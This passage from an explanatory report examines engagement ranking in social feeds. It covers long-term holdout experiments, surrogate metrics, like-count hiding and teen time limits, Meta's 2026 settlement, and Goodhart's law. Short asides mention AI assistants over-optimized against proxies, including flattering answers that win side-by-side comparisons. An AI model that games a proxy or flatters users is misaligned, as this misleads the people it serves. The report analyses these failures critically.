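| Post | Predicted like | Predicted comment | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry political post | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
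| Political explainer | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Holiday photo | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The explainer now ranks above the angry post, as intended. But both have dropped well below the holiday photo, which kept its points for comments. Unless the platform raises some other weight for political posts, the change reduces the amount of politics in the feed as well as changing its tone. Cunningham and colleagues list no measured effects of Facebook's change, so it is unclear which effect was larger in practice.

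Limits on resharing restrict the selection that users do themselves. Each time somebody passes a post on, it is selected again for whatever makes people share. A 2021 meta-analysis of Twitter studies found that each additional moral-emotional word made a message 12% more likely to be shared. If that advantage applied at every step, one such word would make a post 1.8 times as likely to be reshared five times in a row, and 3.1 times as likely to be reshared ten times in a row. This would explain why workshop participants found the worst quality among posts at the end of long reshare chains, and why a platform might restrict those chains but not the first share.

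The experimental evidence on resharing is less encouraging. In research around the 2020 election, academics working with Meta minimized reshared posts in some users' feeds and found no effect on polarization or other political attitudes. The experiment changed only those users' feeds, and everyone else could still reshare, so it could not show what would happen if fewer posts spread or if publishers stopped writing for reshares.

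Caps on repeated sources are the mildest of these limits. They keep a feed from filling with posts from whichever account has the highest predictions that day, and they reduce the advantage that chronological feeds give to frequent posters. X's discount for further posts by the same author is a soft cap, because it never removes more than three-quarters of a post's score. An author whose posts score more than four times as high as everyone else's could still fill the feed. The Bluesky feed that Brady's team tested also limited very frequent posters, but it made several other changes too, so the test can't isolate the cap's effect.

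### Where to set the limit, and who would accept it

Critics object that any particular limit is arbitrary, but a quantilizer's limit can at least be calculated. If the base distribution causes harm once in 10,000 decisions and the operator can tolerate harm once in 1,000, q should be 0.1. The rule of Aouad and colleagues ties the KL budget to the amount of data, but it gives the rate at which the budget should grow, not its exact size. A developer would need to know the true reward to calculate the peak of the overoptimization curve.

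A developer can save versions of the model during training, test them against careful human review, and keep the best. This also optimizes for the human review, but much less than training against it would. Choosing the best of 20 saved versions applies roughly 2 nats of pressure, about the same as best-of-20 selection. A platform could similarly vary how strongly its feed favours high predicted engagement across groups of users, and ask each group how satisfied they are. The companies' published tests of survey signals added new terms to the ranking but did not vary its overall strength.

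Competition is a more serious objection for feeds than for assistants. If Facebook gave everyone a chronological feed and people spent 20% less time on it, some of that time would probably go to apps that rank by engagement, so users would get only part of the benefit of Facebook's loss. A law that covers every large platform reduces this disadvantage, and European Union law already gives users a right to a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. But an option limits optimization only for the people who choose it, and few Twitter users had opted out of the algorithmic feed.

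An AI developer that stops optimizing for a proxy when its assistant's real quality peaks gives up nothing of real value, because optimizing further would make the assistant worse. Rivals that optimize further would win its customers only if those customers judged assistants by the same proxy, for example by picking the more flattering answer in a side-by-side comparison.

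## Holdout groups and long-term outcome metrics

Platforms usually run a short experiment to judge the effect of replacing or weakening a ranking signal. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Experiments at these platforms typically last from three days to three months, and an earlier survey of 13 organizations found that most experiments end within two weeks. The companies care about results over a quarter or a year, so they extrapolate from these shorter experiments.

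### Why a short test can favour a harmful change

Some effects fade as the novelty wears off. Pinterest found that badges, small marks that alert users to something new, raised daily active users by 7% at first but by only 2.5% in the long run. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a Microsoft test with about 300,000 users in each group. A change to what people saw when they first opened an updated app significantly reduced page views in the first week, but the difference was no longer significant by the end of the third week.

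Other effects grow over time. People who see more clickbait in their feeds may click on it today but stop opening the app next month. Workshop participants said that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily active users takes about a month to reach half its final size. For example, a change could immediately raise the number of posts each active user views by 0.5% but eventually drive away 1% of active users, about half of them in the first month.

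| Time since the change | Views per active user | Active users | Total views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | +0.5% | −0.15% | +0.35% |
| 2 weeks | +0.5% | −0.28% | +0.22% |
| 1 month | +0.5% | −0.50% | 0 |
| 3 months | +0.5% | −0.88% | −0.38% |
| Eventually | +0.5% | −1.00% | −0.50% |

A company that decided after two weeks would launch the change unless its test was large enough to detect a loss of about one active user in 350.

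Counting departures doesn't always help either. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) models a service that new users join at a steady rate and leave at a rate that depends on their traits and the quality of the recommendations. In one simulation, a new algorithm greatly improves recommendations for users the old one served badly and slightly worsens them for users the old one served well. The figures below follow from Ma's formulas.

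| | Old algorithm | New algorithm, first period | New algorithm, eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average recommendation quality (0 to 1) | 0.625 | 0.637 | 0.611 |
| Users who leave per period | 14.1% | 13.6% | 14.6% |
| Number of users (old algorithm = 100) | 100 | 100.4 | 96.5 |

The gains come quickly because badly served users turn over fast, while the losses come slowly because the most loyal users still stay for more than 13 periods on average, down from 16. The number of users stays above its old level until the seventh period, so if a period is a month, the change looks good for half a year. Ma chose the numbers to show that this can happen, so the model is not evidence of how often it does.

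### How a holdout group works

A *holdout group* is a randomly chosen set of users who don't get a change, often for months or years, while everyone else does. Both groups experience the same holidays, news and other app updates, so any difference that develops between them comes from the change or from chance. A company can withhold one feature or everything a team launches over six months. Withholding everything lets the company measure the combined effect of many launches, including effects too small to detect individually, but it can't show which launch caused the effect.

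To run a holdout group, engineers have to keep the old version working alongside the new one, and users in the group miss any real improvement. They may also be harmed if the company withholds a protection. Meta uses a milder design to test its enforcement, holding out a small sample of rule-breaking posts instead of a group of people. It acts on those posts within seven days and never delays action on severe violations such as child exploitation. This design can measure how much exposure to such posts enforcement prevents, but not whether people gradually leave a service with worse content.

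A holdout, like the browser-extension experiments, can't show how creators and friends would respond if the change applied to everyone. If a company holds out 1% of users, the normal ranking still applies to the other 99%, so a clickbait publisher has little reason to write differently. Cunningham and colleagues mention this limit for the long-running chronological groups, whose results cover only viewers.

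Ranking models can also adapt to a change. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomized experiment on a content moderation campaign intended to promote social good. The campaign changed users' behaviour, and the recommender learned from it. Engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended, so an evaluation that stopped with the campaign would have missed the lasting effect.

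Dropout can make a harmful change look beneficial if analysts count only the people who remain. Suppose 1,000 users average 30 minutes a day, and a change drives away 100 light users who each spent 10 minutes. The remaining 900 average 32.2 minutes, which looks like a 7% gain, although total time has fallen by 3%. Analysts avoid this error by counting everyone assigned to the group, with zero minutes for those who left. Short tests have a related bias toward heavy users, because occasional visitors may not open the app during the test.

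### Cases in which the sign reversed

In its "minimal integrity holdout", Facebook gave a random group of users a ranking formula with fewer quality terms. Removing the terms that demoted clickbait and "adsfarm" pages had the largest effect. The table compares the result with three other reversals that Sigerson and colleagues collected.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook: fewer quality terms | Posts viewed up by about 0.4% after 1 month | Lower overall activity after 2 years |
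| YouTube: demotion of tabloid-style videos | Watch time down by 0.5% after 3 weeks | Watch time above the holdout group's after 3 months |
| Facebook: fewer notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent higher after 1 year |
| Bing: deliberately less relevant search results | Users put more effort into refining their queries | Users came back less often |

The Facebook holdout is the most relevant case for feeds because it tested the quality terms directly and ran for two years. But the first result comes from a leaked document and the second from a book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. Cunningham and colleagues also give no figure for the eventual decline. The YouTube account comes from a book too, which quotes a company executive.

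Facebook tested sending some users only a few notifications, such as those it predicted they would rate 5 out of 5. Members of its data science team, quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023), suspected that satisfied users would eventually use the app more, so they kept the experiment running for a year. Usage fell, slowly recovered and ended higher than with the usual notifications. The team credits "less disruption" and reports that satisfaction also rose. The quoted account doesn't include the size of either gain.

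Instagram has since cut its notifications as well. Meta (2022) describes a model that sends a notification when it is likely to change what the user does, instead of when the user is likely to click on it. The model substantially reduced the number sent, with no decline in engagement. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) reports another large reduction and a higher click-through rate. The higher rate is weaker evidence, because dropping the least interesting notifications raises it even if nobody clicks more often.

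Reversals are uncommon. In 200 Netflix experiments, a decision made at two weeks would have matched one made at two months 95% of the time. Microsoft researchers looked for an experiment in which a significant result had later become significant in the opposite direction, and found none. Workshop participants thought published work exaggerates the problem because reversals make better stories.

These findings are a good reason not to run every test for a year, but they are less reassuring about the remedies for engagement ranking. Participants said reversals are more common with changes to content quality or relevance signals, aggressive charging in games, and some pricing tests. The Netflix comparison also ends at two months, too early to detect a slow change like the one in Facebook's notification test. If Netflix's 5% applied to a company that runs 10,000 experiments a year, 500 of its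 decisions would differ after two months.

### Google's study of ad blindness

Showing more ads raises Google's revenue at once, but people who keep seeing poor ads may learn to ignore them, which Google's researchers call *ad blindness*. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how they separated this learning from the immediate effect of the extra ads.

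One method adds a "post-period". After months of different treatment, both groups see the same ads, so any remaining difference in how often they click comes from what they learned earlier. But this method gives a result only at the end of the experiment. A second method compares two groups that see the same ads on the same day. The first group has had the new ad settings for months, while Google picks a new second group each day from users who normally have the old settings. If the first group clicks on 1.8% of ads and the second on 2.0%, for example, long exposure has reduced clicking by a tenth.

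In *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), Hohnhold and colleagues tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, users' willingness to click moved gradually toward a new level, along a roughly exponential curve. They attribute the shifts to the quality of the ads and landing pages that users had seen before. Google followed users by browser cookie, and people who keep the same cookie for months may be unusual, which could bias the results. But that bias would not explain why ad quality reliably predicted the size of the effect. The experiments could not capture how advertisers would respond.

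The study led to changes in Google's search ads. Google had already adjusted its ad auction in 2011 to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click, and it then cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say this was good for both users and the business.

### Predicting the long run from short-run measures

Google's studies usually took about three months of treatment each, so even Google had only a few to learn from. Companies therefore look for a *surrogate metric*, a short-run measure used to predict a long-run outcome. The simplest is the short-run value of the outcome itself. For example, a company might use the number of active users in the first two weeks to predict the number in six months. Workshop participants said that it is often hard to find a surrogate that predicts better than this.

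Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang developed a more elaborate method, the *surrogate index*. Analysts use older data to estimate a function h, which predicts the long-run outcome from a set of short-run measures S and the user's background characteristics. They then apply it to the new experiment:

Predicted long-run effect = average h in the treatment group − average h in the control group

The method assumes that the short-run measures capture every route by which the change affects the long-run outcome. Suppose that in the older data, each additional visit in one week is associated with five more visits over the next six months. Two new features each add 0.2 visits in the test week, one by improving the posts and the other by sending more notifications. The index predicts one extra visit over the next six months for each feature. If the notifications later irritate people into switching them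 off, the prediction for the second feature is too high, because the irritation reduces later visits without affecting the first week's count.

The link between early and later behaviour must also be causal, and it must still hold in the new experiment. People with plenty of free time use an app heavily both this week and next year, so the older data can exaggerate how much an extra visit now will matter later. Pandora, a music service, varied the number of audio ads in a 21-month experiment, and the effects after a year could be more than double those at two months. When researchers used a range of sophisticated methods to estimate the long-run effects from non-experimental data, the results were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

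Learning the relationship between short-run and long-run effects from past experiments is safer, but few companies have run enough long experiments, and directly comparing the two effects across experiments gives a biased estimate. A group that happens to contain more heavy users will look better on both measures, so the effects will appear strongly related even when analysts randomly assign users to groups and change nothing. Analysts can avoid this bias by randomly splitting each experiment's users in half, then measuring the short-run effect in one half and the long-run effect in the other.

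In *Save, Revisit, Retain*, Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025) tested a surrogate at Pinterest. They trained the ranking model to predict whether a user would save an item and come back to it, either by tapping on it within a week or by scrolling past it again on the same day. They added this prediction to the value function for Related Pins, which handles about half of Pinterest's traffic. In a two-month test on 24 million users, the number of active users rose by 0.1%.

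Users who returned to a saved item sooner were also more active over the following month, but Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that active users may simply return sooner. The experiment avoids that problem by measuring active users directly. It supports using this signal in ranking, but it doesn't justify assuming that every later increase in revisits will bring people back.

Spotify tried ranking podcasts by their predicted contribution to long-term listening. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) reports that users who received these rankings listened to 1.7% more podcast minutes in the eighth week, and warns that early measurements can severely understate such gains.

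### Why well-being is hard to use as a test metric

A company that wants its users to be better off could measure well-being instead of visits. The difficulty is that ranking changes usually move broad outcomes such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations. To compare two equal groups at the usual 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of d standard deviations, the number of people needed in each group is:

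n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For an effect of 0.03, n is 15.68 / 0.0009, or about 17,400. The last column of the table assumes that one user in 50 answers the survey.

| True effect, in standard deviations | Answers needed per group | Users to ask per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 392 | 19,600 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 | 314,000 |
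| 0.03 | 17,400 | 871,000 |
| 0.01 | 157,000 | 7.8 million |

Surveying the same people before the change as well would allow a smaller sample. If their earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.7, the number needed falls by about half, but everyone has to answer twice. A larger sample doesn't fix the bias that arises if unhappy users leave before the second survey.

The largest platforms can collect this many answers, but not for each of thousands of experiments. Collecting them for a holdout that covers many launches would be easier. Ten changes that each lower well-being by 0.01 would probably all pass their separate tests, but about 1,600 answers per group would be enough to detect their combined effect of 0.1. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people after its 2018 "meaningful social interactions" change and found no difference in general well-being from a six-month holdout group.

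An average can also hide serious harm to a minority. If a change lowers well-being by 0.3 standard deviations for a tenth of users and no one else, the average falls by only 0.03. Measures of specific harms are more useful here than measures of general well-being. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that it could reduce teenagers' unwanted contact from strangers but that general well-being was very hard to improve. In 2020 Instagram compared users with a holdout group and found that recent changes had made the bullying users reported less severe, though no less common.

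### Retention is also a proxy

In most of these long-run tests, a change counts as a success if people use the product more. According to Law & Liberty's review of Horwitz's book *Broken Code*, Facebook called its measure of daily use its "North Star", and Horwitz considers it reckless to rely on such metrics without studying the effects on people. People can also keep using a product out of compulsion, so a longer test might only make a company better at creating habits.

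There is evidence that retention often follows quality. Facebook users became less active when their feeds had fewer protections against clickbait, and Bing's users came back less often when its results got worse. In Facebook's notification test, satisfaction and usage both rose. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when people click on something, realize they don't want it and carry on anyway. Survey respondents said this wasted their time and frustrated them, and on e-commerce and short-video platforms the behaviour was associated with lower activity. When a video platform with millions of users stopped treating it as a sign of interest, next-day retention rose by up to 0.67%.

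Zou and colleagues cite research showing that people return to products out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives. Even in the potato-chip model of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, where the user's reflective side decides whether to open the app, retention did not reveal that the user's benefit was shrinking. If impulse also drives that decision, people may keep returning to a service that leaves them worse off.

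Retention metrics are better at detecting content that annoys people than content they find hard to resist. Clickbait disappoints readers, and some of them leave, but an endless feed of videos that people enjoy and later regret might never reduce the number of daily users. To detect that kind of harm, a company could ask both its holdout group and its other users, including those who have left, whether they spend more time on the service than they would like.

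## Hidden like counts, break reminders and time limits

A company can also leave its ranking system unchanged and instead hide the number of likes under a post, suggest a break after a long session, or lock the app after two hours. Hiding likes reduces the social feedback that users get, while reminders and time limits add *friction*, a little extra time or effort. A feed tuned for watch time will still fill the permitted two hours with whatever holds attention best. In the potato-chip model, a reminder gives the user's reflective side an extra chance to leave, but it doesn't change how much the content makes the user want more.

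The effect of hidden like counts, break reminders and time limits depends heavily on whether they are on by default and how easily users can bypass them.

| Feature | On by default? | How a user gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram's hidden like counts, 2021 | No | By never turning them on |
| TikTok's 60-minute limit for under-18s, 2023 | Yes | By typing a passcode |
| Instagram's 60-minute reminder for teenagers, 2024 | Yes | By dismissing it |
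| Two-hour limit for US teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, due in 2027 | Yes | By getting a parent's permission |
| one sec, an app that delays the opening of other apps | No, the user installs it | By waiting a few seconds and confirming |

### Hidden like counts

In 2019 Facebook and Instagram tested hidden like counts under the internal name Project Daisy. According to *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), a case study that draws on internal Meta documents, the company wanted to ease teenagers' anxiety about likes and improve its own reputation. The prototype hid a post's like count from everyone except its creator.

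An internal Instagram study found that hiding likes reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2%, according to Cunningham and colleagues. If that was a proportional fall, a starting rate of 30% would have dropped to about 29.4%. General well-being did not change. Teenagers in focus groups had said that like counts made them anxious, but in 2020 employees told Zuckerberg that they had seen no "movements in overall well-being measures", according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted by Screenagers, a website about young people and screens.

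In *Why Instagram's Like Hiding Saga is a PR Stunt*, the artist Ben Grosser argues that the test could hardly have found anything else, because Instagram left all the other numbers in its interface in place. Creators could also still see their own totals, so a teenager whose photo got few likes still knew it. These are good reasons to call the treatment weak, but they don't show that a stronger one would have worked. General well-being is hard to change in any case.

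By April 2021 the company was moving from hiding like counts to letting users choose. *Are you 'frenvious' on Instagram?* (Abril, 2021) describes a test in which users could hide the likes on their own posts, hide them on everyone else's, or leave everything as it was. According to an internal document from that year, 0.72% of users hid like counts when they had to turn the feature on, while 35% left them hidden when it was on by default.

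If the two groups were otherwise alike, about a third of users would accept either setting. The remaining 65% turned the counts back on, so many people evidently want to see them. Hiding counts by default therefore reaches far more people than offering a switch, but it also annoys more of them.

In its lawsuit against Meta, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2023) lists the "vetoing" of Project Daisy among the company's decisions not to adopt measures it knew could reduce harm to young people. The 2% result only modestly supports that accusation. The low uptake of the optional version is stronger evidence that the feature Meta eventually offered could not have helped many people.

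Researchers outside the companies have had to rely on changes that platforms make for their own reasons. X, for example, used to show everyone who had liked a post, then made that information private. *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (2026) examined 153,704 posts by 1,045 accounts, which had received over 324 million likes, and found that people did not become more willing to like political or partisan material after the change. In a separate survey experiment with 203 X users, some people, especially those with more education and income, said they would like such posts a little more in private, but the average did not change significantly. The study concerns the names behind the likes rather than the count, so it provides little evidence about social comparison, but it does suggest that hiding a social signal can change behaviour less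 than expected.

### Break reminders and dismissible limits

Instagram introduced "Take a Break" in late 2021. Users who turned it on got a reminder after 10, 20 or 30 minutes of continuous use. The company said that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on, but it did not say how many had set them or whether they then spent less time on the app. People who ignore a reminder have little reason to turn it off, so the 90% figure does not show that the reminders reduced use.

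According to Meta's internal documents from 2022, which Cunningham and colleagues cite from the Massachusetts case, young users rarely changed their settings, and some called trying to change their notifications "overwhelming". Instagram's Teen Accounts, which Gizmodo's *Meta increases social media safety restrictions for minors as legal backlash intensifies* dates to 2024, avoid this problem by applying restrictions automatically, including a reminder to leave the app after 60 minutes a day and muted notifications at night. Meta said in April 2025 that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 had kept the default restrictions. That figure partly reflects a rule that users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen them, and it doesn't measure how many closed the reminder and kept scrolling.

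A teenager can also avoid these defaults by giving a false date of birth. Business Today's *Instagram to use AI to catch teens posing as adults* reports that in November 2026 Meta announced a worldwide expansion of software that estimates whether an account belongs to a teenager, even if its owner claims to be an adult. Meta can move users identified as teenagers into Teen Accounts, so how many teenagers each default reaches depends on how accurate the estimates are.

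TikTok's time limit is a rare case where the effect of a dismissible default has been measured. Since 2023, the app has stopped users under 18 after 60 minutes a day and asked them for a passcode to continue. According to internal documents in Kentucky's 2024 lawsuit against the company, average use in TikTok's tests fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, or 1.4%. The filing also quotes a project manager saying that the goal was not to reduce time spent. Kentucky, as the plaintiff, chose which documents to cite, but the small effect is plausible. Average use stayed far above 60 minutes, so many teenagers must have entered the passcode. Some chatbots now show break reminders, which could have a similar weakness.

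### Limits that people set for themselves

Limits work better when people choose them in advance. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports a randomized experiment with about 2,000 American adults who used Android phones. One group received an app that let them set daily time limits on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and their web browsers. A new limit took effect the next day, so people chose it before they were tempted. Nobody paid them to set limits, yet their use of these apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks.

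Someone with perfect self-control would gain nothing from this tool, because she could stop whenever she wanted to. People did use it, and they used their phones less as a result, which is evidence that part of their normal use went against their own plans. Some participants in the experiment also received payments to cut back for three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day during those weeks and was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments ended. Using a phone today seems to create a habit that raises use later, and a temporary reduction weakens that habit.

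The researchers put both results into an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. The time limits removed about half that much. One explanation is that people underestimate how much they will be tempted and set their limits too loosely. This fits the researchers' finding that participants were only partly aware of their self-control problems. The 22 minutes were measured in the experiment, but the 31% depends on the model's assumptions. Both figures describe adults who volunteered for a study of phone use, and teenagers with an imposed limit may behave differently.

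A self-imposed time limit helps the user, but the ranking system gets no data on why the session ended. It still trains on the user's behavior without distinguishing lapses of self-control from considered choices.

Some apps add friction at the start of a session instead of the end. The app one sec, for example, responds to a tap on Instagram with a short breathing pause, then lets the user continue or turn back. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023) followed 280 users for six weeks. The users turned back 36% of the time, and by the sixth week they tried to open the chosen apps 37% less often than in the first. If the 36% rate also held in the sixth week, 100 attempts in the first week would have become 63 in the sixth, and users would have opened the app in about 40 of those.

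These are large numbers for such a small obstacle, but the field study had no control group, and its participants had installed the app because they wanted to cut down. In a follow-up online experiment, offering people an explicit way to turn back did more than making them wait. A platform could build that choice into its own app, but it would have little commercial reason to.

### Meta's settlement with the states

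The strictest defaults so far come from the settlement that ended a child safety trial against Meta in August 2026. Meta admitted no wrongdoing but agreed with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories to change how Facebook and Instagram work for teenagers. One default limits teenagers to two hours a day across both apps combined, and Meta says it will combine the time of anyone it detects using several accounts. Another blocks the apps from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either default, as NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports.

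Under a settlement with Meta, break reminders will appear after 15 minutes of continuous use and after totals of 60 and 90 minutes. They will grow longer and more prominent, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (2026). Meta must also hide the like counts on teenagers' own posts. The counts can return only with parental approval, according to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children*, which makes this requirement stricter than the optional successor to Project Daisy.

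Instagram is introducing the break reminders in December 2026, along with an option to see only posts from followed accounts in chronological order. The time limit, night block and hidden like counts will follow in 2027, according to Infobae's *Instagram dejará que los adolescentes desactiven el algoritmo* (2026).

A study in *JAMA*, led by Dimitri Christakis of Seattle Children's, used phone records collected from 1,803 Android users between November 2020 and August 2025 to estimate how many teenagers the rules would reach. naTemat's *Meta ma odciąć nastolatkom Instagram w nocy. Badacze już wiedzą, dokąd uciekną* ("Meta is to cut teenagers off from Instagram at night. Researchers already know where they will flee") reports the results below. The percentages in the last two rows refer to users of the apps concerned.

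| Rule | Facebook and Instagram only | With Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube as well |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hour daily limit | 7.7% | 63.1% |
| Block from midnight to 6 a.m. | 77.8% | 88.3% |
| No notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. | 64.4% | 86.2% |

The time limit would affect so few because Meta's two apps account for only about a fifth of the time these young people spend on the five services. A teenager with that average split would have to spend ten hours a day on all five to reach two hours on Meta's. The night block looks more promising because it would affect anyone who uses the apps after midnight, even for a few minutes. But the table shows whose habits the rules would affect, not by how much. Teenagers could move to another app at midnight, or use Instagram more before then. Christakis is also an expert witness in lawsuits over social media, though the estimates are based on recorded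 phone use.

To address this, the settlement sets stricter limits that would apply if competitors accept similar terms. The daily limit would fall to one hour, and the night block would run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. TikTok and YouTube have so far declined to commit.

Critics object that these measures don't change what the feed is built to do. In The Korea Times' *Time limits, midnight cutoff* (2026), Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta who testified for the states, compared the time limit to allowing someone "two hours of cigarettes a day". He expects teenagers to put the phone down at the limit and still crave more, because the recommendations haven't changed. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta settlement reaches the features not the engine* similarly argues that Meta can remove like counts but will still have its reason for building them.

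The objection is right about the defaults, but a teenager can also choose a chronological feed, which isn't ranked by predicted engagement. Meta has to offer this choice to every new teen account within 10 days of detecting it and again every 90 days, without preselecting an answer, unless the teenager turns the offers off. Repeated prompts should lead more teenagers to switch than a buried setting would, but the experience with like counts suggests that most will keep the feed they have.

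The settlement could also let researchers measure effects that nobody has measured yet. Its obligations apply only in participating states, and Florida has not joined. If Meta doesn't extend the changes there, researchers could compare teenagers in Florida with those in neighbouring states before and after the limits begin. An independent auditor will publish summaries of how well Meta carries out the terms, but these won't show whether teenagers are better off unless the auditor also collects data on sleep, total screen time and use of other apps.

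### Laws that require these features

Legislatures have tried to impose similar limits, and courts have blocked some of them. Virginia's law limited users under 16 to one hour a day on each service unless a parent agreed to more. It took effect on 1 January 2026, and a federal judge blocked it on 27 February. The judge accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting children but found that the law probably violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. CNA's *Judge blocks Virginia law restricting social media for children* (2026) reports that the law required adults to prove their age too, exempted interactive games that might be just as addictive, and could stop a child from watching a long science programme or church service on social media even if the child could watch it on a streaming site.

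One appeals judge said at a hearing that Virginia's law on social media time limits had a "big brother atmosphere", according to Law360's *4th Circ. Judge Sees 'Big Brother' In Va. Social Media Limits*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Rejects Virginia Bid To Enforce Social Media Time Limits* (2026) reports that a divided appeals court refused in August to let the state enforce it. The law was in force for eight weeks, and apparently no one has published data on whether children used social media less during that time.

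California's SB 976, passed in 2024, restricts personalized feeds for minors without parental consent and limits them to one hour by default. It also required platforms to hide like counts from minors by default, but in September 2025 a federal appeals court found that this part probably violated the First Amendment, though it left most of the law in place. Two months later Meta (2025) challenged the feed restrictions in a separate lawsuit, arguing that its choice of posts for teenagers is protected expression. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, also from 2024, restricts algorithmic feeds and night-time notifications for minors. It takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalizes the rules her office proposed in September 2025.

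A company can agree in a settlement to terms that a law might not be able to impose. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports that some observers doubt Meta's concessions would have survived a constitutional challenge if a law or court had ordered them. Those doubts make it hard to extend the same limits to TikTok and YouTube without their consent, but the *JAMA* estimates suggest that a daily limit would reach few teenagers unless those companies join.

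## Whether replacement metrics are gamed in turn

Sceptics argue that replacing a bad metric only restarts the problem, because every replacement is also a proxy, somebody will optimize it, and optimized proxies drift away from the goals they stand for. If so, satisfaction surveys and bridging scores should eventually fail as clicks did.

Every signal discussed so far is a proxy, though some are much closer to the goal than others. Any signal in the value function is also under optimization pressure, because the ranking selects for high values even if no creator tries to cheat. A measure that a company uses only to check its results is under far less pressure. The claim about drift is the weakest of the three, because the damage depends on why the proxy and the goal differ.

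### Four ways for a metric to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes. The examples in the table concern a feed ranked by predicted satisfaction.

| Variety | How the metric fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy tracks the goal imperfectly, so the top scorers owe part of their score to error | The top-ranked videos satisfy people less than the model predicted |
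| Extremal | The proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at extreme values | An unusual kind of video gets a very high score, and most viewers dislike it |
| Causal | The proxy and the goal occur together, but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal | Satisfied viewers save more videos, but a bigger save button raises saves without satisfying anyone |
| Adversarial | People with other aims manipulate the proxy | Creators ask their fans to choose "very satisfied" in the survey |

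Only adversarial failure is gaming in the usual sense. The other three can happen when every creator is honest.

Regressional failure is the mildest, because selecting for a noisy score still brings some gain. If a survey predictor's correlation with actual answers is 0.2 and the relationship is linear, videos that score two standard deviations above the mean will, on average, be about 0.4 standard deviations above the mean in actual satisfaction. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this type as the easiest to correct, because statisticians can discount the scores, whereas extremal failure often comes without warning. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that over-optimizing a proxy can be useless or harmful, depending on how often very large gaps between proxy and goal occur.

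### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies objectives that include some of the things people value and omit others. In its example, the designer of a feed cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the objective includes only revenue and engagement quality. True value is the sum of all four. Because attention is limited, their squares cannot add up to more than 100. The table applies these formulas to a feed that starts out diverse and healthy.

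| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Some optimization | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| More optimization | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that any fixed, incomplete objective can eventually make people arbitrarily worse off if the system keeps optimizing it and the things it omits can fall far enough. As this happens, the objective keeps rising, while true value rises at first and then falls below its starting point. The proof also requires that pushing any one valued thing to an extreme eventually loses more value than it adds.

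These conditions are demanding. Reviewers questioned how well the result applies to current real-world settings, according to NeurIPS's summary of their comments, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). A company would probably also notice falling revenue or rising complaints before its feed reached the last row.

An incomplete replacement can still be an improvement. Adding diversity to the objective raises true value from 14.1 to 17.3 when the objective is maximized, although well-being still falls to zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can gain if they keep revising the objective as conditions change. YouTube and Facebook have both revised their objectives several times.

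### YouTube's move to watch time

Ranking by clicks rewards a misleading title even if viewers leave after ten seconds. In 2012 YouTube began optimizing for a combination of clicks and watch time. Cunningham and colleagues cite the company's report that clicks fell at first but retention rose in the long run. *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021), by YouTube executive Cristos Goodrow, gives the immediate drop in views as 20%.

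Watch time can be gamed too. A 20-minute video that people abandon halfway gets ten minutes of watch time per view, twice as much as a five-minute video that everyone finishes, so creators have a reason to pad their videos. Many did stretch them past ten minutes, but for years this also let them insert advertisements in the middle, so ranking was not the only cause.

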